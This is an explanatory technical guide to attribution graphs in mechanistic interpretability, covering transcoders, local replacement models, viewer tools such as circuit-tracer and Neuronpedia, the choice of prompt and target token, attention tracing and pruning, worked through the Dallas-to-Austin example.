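# Attribution-graph viewers and the manual grouping of features into supernodes

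## Features, transcoders and attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps the internal steps that led a language model to one predicted word. Its nodes stand for pieces of the model's internal activity on one prompt, and the weight on each arrow measures how much one piece raised or lowered another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes in terms a person can follow. A program calculates the nodes and arrows, but the result is far too large to read, so a person works through it in a browser, discards most of it, names what is left and merges it into a few labelled boxes. The finished explanation therefore combines calculation with human judgement, and readers need to know something about what the program does to tell the two apart.

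Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the technique and tested it mostly on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Outsiders could not run the method on either model. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library, circuit-tracer, with worked examples on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows, and the group Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can type in a prompt and get a graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and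 colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, counted over 7,000 graphs generated on the site. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, later traced circuits in five Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the table of supported models on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page goes up to a Gemma-3 model of 27 billion.

### From tokens to logits

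A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model outputs "Austin". The model first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a long list of numbers). The model's layers then add further vectors at each position, and researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position, the one for "is", with one vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, which is that token's raw score for coming next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

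Two kinds of layer add to the stream. Attention layers carry information between positions. Each attention head calculates weights that determine how much a position draws from each earlier position, then copies across a transformed version of what is there. In the Dallas prompt, some head has to bring information from "Dallas" to "is", since the model has no other way to move it. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work within a single position. They pass its vector through many neurons, each of which sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function, and add the result back into the stream.

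Explaining "Austin" neuron by neuron mostly fails because neurons tend to be polysemantic: a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A reader would therefore learn very little from a list of the neurons active on "Dallas". Ameisen and colleagues attribute polysemanticity partly to superposition, the idea that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

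### Features and transcoders

Researchers get round this by training an auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's activity in different units, called features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activations that is active on few inputs and often matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas or the intention to name a capital city next. A feature may not match any such concept, because the auxiliary network is trained for accuracy and sparsity, not for whether its features make sense to a person.

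For attribution graphs the auxiliary network is a transcoder, which takes the vector that enters an MLP layer and learns to predict the vector that comes out. Hanna and Ameisen write it as two operations:

```
z  = f(W_enc · h + b_enc)
h̃' = W_dec · z + b_dec
```

Here h is the MLP's input, z is the list of feature activations, and h̃' is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. The function f sets low values to zero, so most features are inactive on any token. Each feature has a row in W_enc, its encoder vector, which is the pattern it detects, and a column in W_dec, its decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training does not change the language model. It minimises the gap between the estimate and the true output, along with the amount of activity in z. The list z is far longer than the input, and the Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features each.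 The largest transcoder for 18L had 10 million features over all layers, with an average of 88 active on a token.

An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also finds features, but it reconstructs activations at only one place in the model. It describes what the model represents there but doesn't explain the computation that follows. Tracing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it still requires going through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, and the result holds only for the input at hand. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) addressed this problem by replacing the whole MLP with a transcoder, so that the effect of one feature on another splits into a part that depends on the input and a part that depends only on fixed weights. Anthropic's graphs use almost the same idea.

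They do change the transcoder. A per-layer transcoder reads from one MLP layer's input and writes to that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so that the estimate for layer ℓ adds up contributions from every feature at or below it:

```
ŷ(ℓ) = Σ over ℓ' ≤ ℓ of  W_dec(ℓ'→ℓ) · a(ℓ')
```

Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs shorter. Models often repeat a signal, with similar features at successive layers passing on the same concept. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder put all of them into features at layer 1. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7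 with the per-layer ones.

Cross-layer transcoders need more compute than per-layer ones because each feature needs a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. The paper's estimate is about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model. The first version of circuit-tracer used only per-layer transcoders. In the Copenhagen case, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it doesn't show the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer, as the per-layer graph does. If the real model works that way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate.

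### The replacement model and its local version

A replacement model is a copy of the original model in which a trained transcoder replaces every MLP layer. It keeps the original's attention layers but has features in place of MLP neurons. If it behaved just like the original, researchers could study it instead.

With the largest transcoder for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew those prompts from ordinary pretraining-style text and kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. This filter removes easy tokens, on which agreement would presumably be higher, but also tokens that the original gets wrong. Small reconstruction errors cause part of the mismatch. The average error was about 11.5% for this transcoder and 21.7% for the largest Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder,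 which had 30 million features. Each layer's error also feeds into the next layer, so transcoders further up receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

The remedy is to build a model for a single prompt instead of one that works for all text. Hanna and Ameisen describe in detail the three operations needed to build this local replacement model.

1. Run the original model on the prompt, record what goes into and comes out of each MLP layer, and substitute the transcoders for the MLPs.
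2. At each layer and position, subtract the transcoder's estimate from the MLP's recorded output. Add the difference back as a constant vector.
3. Freeze the attention patterns at the values they took on this prompt. Do the same with the denominators of the normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it.

The error terms from the second step guarantee that the outputs match the original model's. If an MLP wrote the value 10 in some direction and the transcoder wrote only 8, the error term adds the missing 2. The next layer then receives exactly what it received in the original model, and the same holds for each later layer up to the logits. Attention patterns and normalisation both depend nonlinearly on the residual stream. Freezing them leaves the threshold inside each feature as the only nonlinearity, so everything between one feature and the next is multiplication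 and addition.

The construction guarantees this exact match on one prompt, so the match doesn't show that the features perform the same computation as the neurons. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing and always output zero would produce an exact match, because the error terms would contain the entire output of every MLP. Nor does the match show that the two models would still agree if someone changed an activation partway through, because the error terms are recorded constants and would stay the same. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and becomes less accurate farther away. They use the term mechanistic faithfulness for the extent to which the two models respond alike to changes in activations. Measuring it requires experiments on the original model.

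### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph is the wiring diagram of the local replacement model. It has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | A token of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Logit | A candidate for the next token | Yes | No |

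A feature active at three positions gives three nodes. Features that are inactive throughout the prompt give none, so the graph cannot directly show that the model reached its answer because a feature stayed inactive.

Error nodes influence other nodes, but nobody can interpret them, and nothing leads into them, so a path traced backwards from the answer ends when it reaches one. This is a nuisance on ordinary text, and it can make a graph useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the origin of the refusal, but the graph did make this failure visible. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to the image-reading model Gemma-3-4b-it, defines its graphs with embeddings, features and logits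 as the only nodes, so a reader cannot see from such a graph how much the transcoders missed.

Edges run from a source node s to a target node t, and the weight of an edge between two features is a product:

```
A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)
```

The first factor, a(s), is how active the source feature is on this prompt. The second is the virtual weight, so named because no single stored parameter of the model holds it. To get it, one takes the source's decoder vector, follows it along every linear route to the target, and measures how well what arrives lines up with the target's encoder vector. In full:

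```
w(s→t) = Σ over ℓ of  W_dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ · J(ℓ→t) · W_enc(t)
```

The sum covers each layer ℓ that the source writes to before the target reads. With per-layer transcoders there is only one such layer, so the sum has one term. The matrix J collects all the routes. Some go directly through the residual stream, and others pass through one or more attention heads, scaled by the frozen attention weights. The direct routes contribute the same virtual weight on every prompt, but the routes through attention depend on the attention pattern, so w as a whole is specific to the prompt. The formula is the same for embedding and error nodes, except that they have no activation to multiply by and their own vector replaces the decoder vector.

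The formula has a useful consequence. Because every route is linear, a target feature's pre-activation, meaning its value before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges:

```
h(t) = Σ over s of  A(s→t)
```

Any bias terms in the model or the transcoder add a constant. As an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature in the running example might receive input from two features and an error node. A "Dallas" feature with activation 5 and virtual weight 0.6 contributes 3.0, a "state" feature with activation 2 and virtual weight 0.4 contributes 0.8, and the error node subtracts 0.5. The pre-activation is therefore 3.3, and if the threshold is 1, the Texas feature is active. Most of the pre-activation comes from "Dallas" and a little from "state", and this breakdown is exact for the local replacement model. By the same sum, doubling the Dallas feature's activation would raise the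 pre-activation to 6.3. That is only a guess about the original model, where the attention patterns, the normalisation and the other features could all change in response.

Calculating the edges takes little compute compared with training the transcoders. For each target, the program places the encoder vector at the point where the target reads and runs one backward pass, the operation that training uses to compute gradients. This pass gives the weights of all edges into the target. For a logit node, the program starts from the token's vocabulary vector minus the average over all tokens, so the edges measure support for a specific token, such as "Austin", rather than for all tokens at once. Hanna and Ameisen report times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

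Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information heads moved but not why they moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after another "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer. But it doesn't show that a head attended to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the method to explain attention patterns, and Neuronpedia now offers a version with attention tracing, but the standard graphs still treat the patterns as given.

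### The Dallas prompt from start to finish

The Dallas prompt became the standard example because its answer seems to need an intermediate fact that the prompt never mentions. The hypothesis is that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. A model could also have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text, and its output would be the same. Lindsey and colleagues used the wording "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" on Claude 3.5 Haiku and found both a route through Texas features and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The joint review by Lindsey and colleagues describes the same combination in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker model, for "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Including the plain version used here, there are three wordings, and each has its own graph because the activations, error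 terms and attention patterns change with the prompt.

For this prompt, a person enters the text, chooses "Austin" as the token to explain, and has the program generate the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The program then prunes the graph to a limit the person can set, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. The person opens the features one at a time, reads text on which each is active and the tokens it promotes, and gives them labels such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Several features usually need nearly the same label, and the person groups these into supernodes, which are the boxes of the final diagram. This diagram describes the local replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original model by changing a group's activations and observing the effects. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" group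 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" group weakened, the "say a capital" group hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states.

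## Choosing a viewer, a prompt and a target token

Anyone can repeat the Dallas example in a browser, but they first have to choose a program, the wording of the prompt, the next token to explain and the transcoders to load. Each choice changes the graph. Some questions can't be answered with a standard graph whatever the settings, and it helps to recognise them before putting hours into labelling.

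### The tools

The interface that most outsiders use began as Anthropic's own. Ameisen and colleagues published its front-end code, which runs in the browser and draws the graph but doesn't calculate it.

The circuit-tracer library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) computes an attribution graph, opens it in Anthropic's interface and runs interventions on the model. Running it locally requires a graphics card with about 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2-2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Google's free Colab service can also run it, but only for Gemma-2-2B. The user needs trained transcoders for every MLP layer of the chosen model, because the library does not train them.

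Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that version 0.3.1 of circuit-tracer accepts any model in the widely used Transformers library, once the user supplies a short mapping of the model's parts. This feature uses an engine called nnsight. According to the page for version 0.5.0 on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, nnsight is still experimental, and it is slower and uses more memory than the default engine.

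It is hard to tell which copy of the library is the main one. The 2025 paper links to a repository under the account safety-research. The PyPI page lists a repository under decoderesearch for citation, but its installation instructions and signed upload record point to a third account, Caerii, and the page has no explanation of how the accounts are related. Anyone who publishes a graph should probably note the library version and repository they used.

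Neuronpedia needs no installation. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), published when the site launched its circuit tracer in June 2025, reported that a graph takes a few seconds to generate and that users can save and share it. Programmers can request graphs through an API. Users can also upload graphs they made elsewhere, with other models or methods, if the file follows a published format. A validator on the site lists any errors in the file. Researchers at the company Goodfire uploaded a graph of GPT-2 Small this way. Anyone can also explore Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the site.

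Some limits that people still repeat about Neuronpedia may no longer hold. In August 2025, the site added steering and a second model, Qwen3-4B, but capped prompts at 64 tokens and left steering off for Qwen3-4B. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) described both restrictions as temporary. The site has since added Gemma 3 models, and *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reported that a new engine now runs all its production work, including circuit tracing. Because the cap dates from the software this engine replaced, a longer prompt is worth trying. Steering is certain only for Gemma-2-2B, the one model for which PyPI's page mentions it.

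*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) is a library suited to people who want to train their own cross-layer transcoders. It trains them, uses circuit-tracer to compute the graph, and displays the result in an interface written with Dash, a Python framework for web pages. The code is available under the permissive MIT licence. Its developers wanted something easier to modify than Neuronpedia, and they tested it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training for the Llama model took about 17 hours on eight H100 chips, so the library is impractical for a quick look at one prompt. Users can merge features into clusters, draw edges between clusters and intervene on a whole cluster at once. A background job calculates the effects of the edges they draw, whereas circuit-tracer takes the edges between pinned nodes from the graph it has already computed.

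### Four panes and a link

Circuit-tracer's window has four panes. The first shows the whole graph, with the prompt's tokens along the bottom and the model's layers stacked above them, and has a control for how much of the graph to hide. Clicking a node there fills the second pane with the nodes that most affect it and the nodes it most affects. The third pane shows the passages of text on which the selected feature is most active, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and summary statistics. The fourth holds the subgraph, the small set of nodes the user has chosen to keep.

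For the Dallas prompt, a person might start at the "Austin" logit and click its strongest input in the second pane. If the third pane then shows passages about Texas, the person can type in "Texas" as the label and pin the node by Ctrl-clicking it (Cmd-clicking on a Mac). Holding G and clicking several pinned nodes merges them into a supernode, which can be renamed by clicking the name below it. On Neuronpedia, a description written by a language model appears as soon as the pointer rests on a feature. The local version of circuit-tracer has no such descriptions, so its users read the passages without first seeing a suggested interpretation.

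The finished circuit goes into the page's address. Copying the address copies the circuit, and Hanna and colleagues point out that a script can also read the supernodes out of it and use them as targets for interventions. Their own link to an annotated Dallas graph, with the web encoding removed and most of the entries cut, contains this:

```
slug              gemma-fact-dallas-austin
pruningThreshold  0.6
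pinnedIds         27_22605_10, E_26865_9, 20_15589_9, 20_15589_10, ...
supernodes        ["Texas", 20_15589_9, 19_7477_9, 16_25_9, ...], ...
```

The slug is the name of the stored graph. Each feature identifier gives the feature's layer, its number within that layer and its position in the prompt, counting from zero, so 20_15589_9 is feature 15589 of layer 20 at the word "Dallas". An E marks a token embedding. The entry that begins with 27, a number above the model's last layer, is the "Austin" logit.

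The link mostly records a person's decisions, while the program fetches activations and edge weights from the stored graph. Someone pinned 26 nodes, merged 19 of them into five named groups and left seven on their own. One of the seven, 20_15589_10, is the same feature as a node in the "Texas" group, but active one word later, at "is". There may be a good reason to keep it out of the group, since a Texas feature at the final position can act on the answer directly, but the link doesn't record one. Another person could have included it, which would have changed the diagram but none of the computed numbers.

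### Wording the prompt

The prompt has to stop just before the target token, which takes some planning when the answer is longer than one token. To study acronyms, Ameisen and colleagues gave 18L the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The prompt already contains the first letter, and the rest of the acronym, "DAG", is a single token for that model. Strictly, the target is "dag" in lower case, because the model's vocabulary has a special token that works like a Caps Lock key. A three-token answer would need three graphs, each with the earlier answer tokens added to its prompt.

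Small changes in wording can matter even when they don't change the question. The same researchers put "calc:" in front of the sum 36+59 because 18L is much better at addition with the prefix. Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't need the prefix, but they used it with that model too so that the two models' graphs would be comparable.

A prompt for a chat model contains more than the user's message. In an example for Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia's graph page, the user's question is four words asking for the model's name. The full prompt is 33 tokens, each with its own features, because it also includes the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, a short passage of reasoning, and the reply up to "My name is Q". Whoever wrote the prompt either wrote the reasoning or chose to keep it, and the graph treats that text as given. The graph explains why the model continues from "Q", but not why it would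 have reasoned that way.

### Choosing the target token

By default, circuit-tracer explains the ten most likely next tokens, or as many as it needs to cover 95% of the probability, whichever is fewer. If the model gives one token 97%, the graph has one logit node. For the prompt "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Hanna and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B gives "Austin" 44%, "not" 8%, "the" 5%, and "Texas" and "Fort" about 4% each. These five add up to about 65%. None of the next five can be more likely than "Fort", so the top ten cover less than 95% and the graph includes all ten.

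The graph for this prompt therefore includes some nodes because they support "not" or "Fort". Pruning weights each target by its probability, so "Austin" has the largest weight. A person who wants to explain only "Austin" should still select it as the only target.

It is also possible to trace the difference between two tokens. Because every edge in the local replacement model is linear, the edge into a difference is the difference of the edges:

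```
A(s → basketball − football) = A(s → basketball) − A(s → football)
```

Targeting the difference between two logits instead of a single logit can change which features appear strongest. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, 18L predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and the graph has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and supports basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at Michael Jordan's name, supports basketball and suppresses football. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say a sport" feature adds 2.0 to the basketball logit and 1.8 to the football logit, while a "Michael Jordan" feature adds 1.5 to basketball and subtracts 0.5 from football. In a graph for "basketball" alone, the sport feature is stronger, at 2.0 against 1.5. In a graph for the basketball logit minus the football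 logit, the sport feature contributes only 0.2 and the Jordan feature contributes 2.0.

Both graphs are correct. The graph for "basketball" alone helps to explain why the model outputs "basketball", while the difference graph explains why it outputs "basketball" rather than "football". For the second question, it hardly matters that the model is about to name a sport. The person making the graph chooses the comparison token, though, and with "the" in place of "football", the sport feature would probably reappear. A reader of somebody else's difference graph should check the comparison token first.

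### How many features, and which transcoders

By default, circuit-tracer keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes. Hanna and Ameisen used the same limit in their Qwen-3 study, keeping the most influential features. They reasoned that the rest are unlikely to matter and that large graphs are hard to fit in memory. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, and the table of edges between them grows with the square of their number.

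The sparser the transcoders, the longer a prompt can be before the 7,500-feature limit cuts anything off. Ameisen and colleagues' largest 18L transcoder has 88 active features per token, so a prompt would reach the limit at around 85 tokens. Their largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235, so a prompt would reach it at about 32. Users of circuit-tracer can't load these transcoders, so the figures are only a guide, but they suggest that a prompt of a few sentences can lose features before the user touches the pruning controls.

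The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders has a bigger effect on how the graph reads. The shorter average path given earlier for cross-layer transcoders comes from 18L, with 10 million features for each type of transcoder, and may not carry over to other models. A path's strength is the product of the normalised weights along it from an input token to the output, and the average counts each path's number of steps in proportion to its strength. If two-step paths carried 70% of the strength and three-step paths 30%, the average would be 2.3.

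A longer path has more features to read and label, and it adds a risk that Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. If a signal passes through seven similar features and the transcoder has missed one of them, a person tracing backwards can't follow the signal past the gap. A cross-layer transcoder that needs only one feature for the same signal avoids this problem. But as the Copenhagen example showed, the shorter path may not be the one the original model uses.

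In practice, the model often settles the matter. PyPI's page for version 0.5.0 lists these transcoders:

| Model | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2B | Yes | Yes, in two sizes (426,000 and 2.5 million features) |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | None listed |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | Yes | None listed |
| GPT-OSS, 20B | None listed | Yes |

Only the two small models at the top allow a comparison of both types on the same prompt. The text around a shared graph can mislead readers about which type it used, so the type is worth checking. Hanna and colleagues write that they traced the Dallas prompt with the cross-layer transcoders of 2.5 million features, but Neuronpedia's page lists the graph they link to under its per-layer set for Gemma-2-2B. With per-layer transcoders, some of the six nodes in the graph's "Texas" group may be the same signal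 passing from layer to layer, whereas a reader who relied on the text would expect six distinct steps in the model's use of Texas.

### What a standard graph leaves out

A graph can fail to explain the answer even with sensible settings, often because it takes the attention patterns as given. The "Aunt Sally" graph, which links the earlier "Sally" to the answer, is correct, but a reader could have guessed everything in it from the text. Ameisen and colleagues regard this as something of a step backwards, since older methods had already explained how small models complete such repetitions.

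Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same problem, and the missing part is harder to guess. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model chose B. In the graph, the main support for "B" comes from a feature that is active on text following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model picked out 1945 as the right answer, which is what a reader would most want to know.

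The researchers searched outside the graph and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Interventions showed that these features strongly affect the answer. The researchers guess that attention heads find the option with these features and copy its letter, but they say this involves a lot of conjecture. Alternatively, the model may tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and then attend directly to the letter.

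A graph can have this gap even when its other paths are clear. In the acronym example, "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each have a clear path to "DAG", but "National" has almost no influence. The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by changing where the model attends. A reader who saw only the graph would conclude that the word hardly matters.

Error nodes cause a different failure that is easier to spot. In the graph for the scrambled malware request, the trail back from the refusal ended in error nodes, probably because the transcoders learned from ordinary text and reconstruct the model poorly on such unusual input. Typing the request in normal spelling would probably give a readable graph, but the model might process the scrambled version differently. The replacement score, covered in the next section, can help detect this problem but not the one with attention, because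 even a graph that scores well can take every attention pattern as given.

Viewers don't show features that stayed inactive. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their work on made-up answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for people it knows about suppress them. To use invented numbers again, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1 and receives 3 from its other inputs. If the question is about Michael Jordan, a "known person" feature subtracts 4, so the total is −1 and the "can't answer" feature stays off. Neither the suppression nor its result appears in the graph, although the suppression may be why the model answered instead of declining.

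### Comparing two prompts

Suppressed features can usually be found with a second prompt that leaves them active. The researchers asked about Michael Jordan and then about "Michael Batkin", a name the model didn't recognize. The "can't answer" features were active on the second prompt because there was no known person to suppress them, so the researchers learned which features to look for. They could then add those features to the Jordan graph by hand, as nodes, and see what was suppressing them.

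The method depends on choosing a good pair. If the two prompts differ in several ways, many features will be active in only one of them, and most of those will be irrelevant to the question. If the prompts differ in the wrong way, the important feature will stay inactive in both. Adding nodes by hand also means giving up the ability to explore a graph without a theory, which is one of the attractions of attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues suggest an automatic alternative, turning off active features and looking for inactive ones that become active as a result, but they offer it only as an idea.

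A pair of prompts also helps users find replacement features. Hanna and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", found features for California, and used them to intervene on the original prompt. Neuronpedia users can do something similar without a second graph. Lin describes how to search for a feature missing from the current graph and steer with it, and he got the Dallas prompt to produce "Sacramento" by adding a California feature.

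### Tracing attention

Comparing prompts helps much less with attention, because two standard graphs both leave the attention patterns unexplained. The alternative is to break the patterns themselves into features. An attention head decides how much position i should draw from position j by calculating a score, which multiplies a vector from i (the query) with a vector from j (the key). If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs, leaving aside bias terms and reconstruction error:

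```
score(i, j) = Σ over a, b of  z_a(i) · z_b(j) · m(a, b)
```

Here z_a(i) is the activation of feature a at position i, z_b(j) is the activation of feature b at position j, and m(a, b) is a number that depends on the head's weights and the directions of the two features. In the "Aunt Sally" text, we would hope to find a large term for a pair such as "the current word is Aunt" at the end of the prompt and "the word before was Aunt" at "Sally". That pair would be the explanation missing from the standard graph.

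The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. A hundred features at each position give 10,000 terms for one head and one pair of positions. The effect may also be spread across several heads, so that examining any one of them doesn't explain it clearly. Kamath and colleagues took this approach in July 2025, using features from sparse autoencoders.

By April 2026, anyone could use Neuronpedia to generate graphs that include attention features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced this in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. The graphs come from one of what the research group OpenMOSS calls its complete replacement models, which replace both the attention layers and the MLPs with sparse features. Attention features appear as triangles and transcoder features as circles. Selecting a triangle shows the features and pairs of features that contributed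 most to its attending from one position to another. The release included a Dallas graph in this form. It supports only Qwen3-1.7B, and users now have two kinds of feature to read and label.

Other tools let users examine attention heads outside the graph. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced an interactive viewer that shows how a head behaves across many texts. Anthropic's *headvis* code, which it doesn't maintain, can split a single attention link into the pairs of features behind it. A month after *HeadVis*, Lin and Chanin (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, 2026) put a version on Neuronpedia that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Someone whose graph shows an unexplained jump between two words could use this version to find out what a suspected head usually does, but would have to connect that to the graph themselves.

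CLT-Forge still freezes attention, and Draye and colleagues plan to deal with this by changing the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes the approach, which gives a model extra training so that most of its attention links drop to zero. On ten pruned graphs from GPT-2, accounting for 90% of the attribution between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model than in the original. That leaves far less for a person to inspect, but the graph explains the retrained GPT-2, and the original may reach the same answers in a more complicated way.

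## Setting the pruning thresholds

After the program calculates the raw graph, the pruning threshold controls how much of it stays. This determines which features the user can label, so two people who set the threshold differently can reach different explanations of the same prediction. The pruning algorithm is short enough to work through by hand on a small example.

### How the program ranks nodes

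The program prunes the graph using a measure of how much each node affects the answer, directly or through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call this measure influence.

They start by replacing every edge weight with its absolute value. They then divide the edges into each node by their total, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. In the invented example from earlier, a "Texas" feature received 3.0 from "Dallas", 0.8 from "state" and −0.5 from an error node. The absolute values add up to 4.3, so the three shares are about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.12. The shares go into a matrix with a row for each target t and a column for each source s. The paper uses the letter A for this matrix as well as for the raw edge weights, so square brackets mark the matrix here:

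```
A[t, s] = |A(s→t)| / Σ over s' of |A(s'→t)|
```

The matrix A covers single steps. The strength of a longer path is the product of the shares along it, so A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding all of them gives the matrix B:

```
B = A + A² + A³ + …  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the model, so no path can loop. The form on the right gives the same result with a single matrix inversion.

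A node's influence is its total path strength to the logits, with each logit weighted by the probability p of its token:

```
influence(s) = Σ over logits t of  p(t) · B[t, s]
```

In the Gemma-2-2B example, "Austin" had a probability of 44% and "not" had 8%. A path strength of 0.5 to "Austin" therefore gives a node 0.22, while the same path strength to "not" gives it 0.04.

The last multiplication in the paper's pseudocode is in the wrong order. It multiplies B by the logit weights from the right, which selects edges that leave the logits. The logits have no outgoing edges, so code that follows the pseudocode would give every node a score of zero. The paper's prose describes the correct version, a weighted average of the logit rows.

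### A toy graph

In this small invented graph for the Dallas prompt, "Austin" is the only target, with a weight of 1, and the inputs are already expressed as shares.

| Target | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Austin | Texas 0.5, "say a capital" 0.3, the token "Dallas" 0.1, error node 0.1 |
| Texas | the token "Dallas" 0.8, error node 0.2 |
| "say a capital" | the token "capital" 0.9, the token "Dallas" 0.1 |

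"Dallas" reaches "Austin" in three ways. The direct edge gives 0.1, the path through Texas gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the path through "say a capital" gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, for a total of 0.53. The error node gets 0.1 directly and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 through Texas. The program does this for every node, sorts the results and works out a running share of the total:

| Node | Influence | Running share |
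|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.53 | 29% |
| Texas | 0.50 | 57% |
| "say a capital" | 0.30 | 74% |
| capital | 0.27 | 89% |
| Error node | 0.20 | 100% |

The influences add up to 1.80 rather than 1 because a path from "Dallas" through Texas adds to the influence of both nodes. The total is the average number of steps in a path, because a fifth of the strength reaches "Austin" in one step and four-fifths in two. A threshold of 0.8 therefore keeps 80% of this summed influence, which isn't the same as 80% of what produced the answer.

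The published pseudocode keeps nodes as long as the running share is at or below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, "say a capital" is kept because its running share is 74%. At 0.7 it is pruned, leaving only Dallas and Texas. A reader who saw only the second graph would see how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but not why it named the capital instead of Houston.

The exact stopping rule matters in the toy graph. According to circuit-tracer's PyPI page, the rule keeps nodes with "cumulative influence >= threshold". This presumably means the smallest set of top-ranked nodes that reaches the threshold, in which case "say a capital" would survive at 0.7 too. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, the two rules would normally differ by a single node.

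How a program treats tokens can matter more. The pseudocode doesn't exempt token nodes from pruning, so at a threshold of 0.8 it deletes "capital". The only visible source left for "say a capital" is then "Dallas", which supplies a tenth of its input. A program could avoid this by always keeping the prompt's tokens. Users of circuit-tracer can look for such an exemption in graph.py, which contains the pruning code, or set a very low threshold and see whether any tokens disappear.

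### Pruning the edges

Even a few dozen nodes can have more edges between them than a person wants to look at, so the program prunes the edges too. It recalculates the shares among the surviving nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target. For a logit, it uses the probability as the influence. The program then keeps edges from the highest score down until their combined score reaches the edge threshold.

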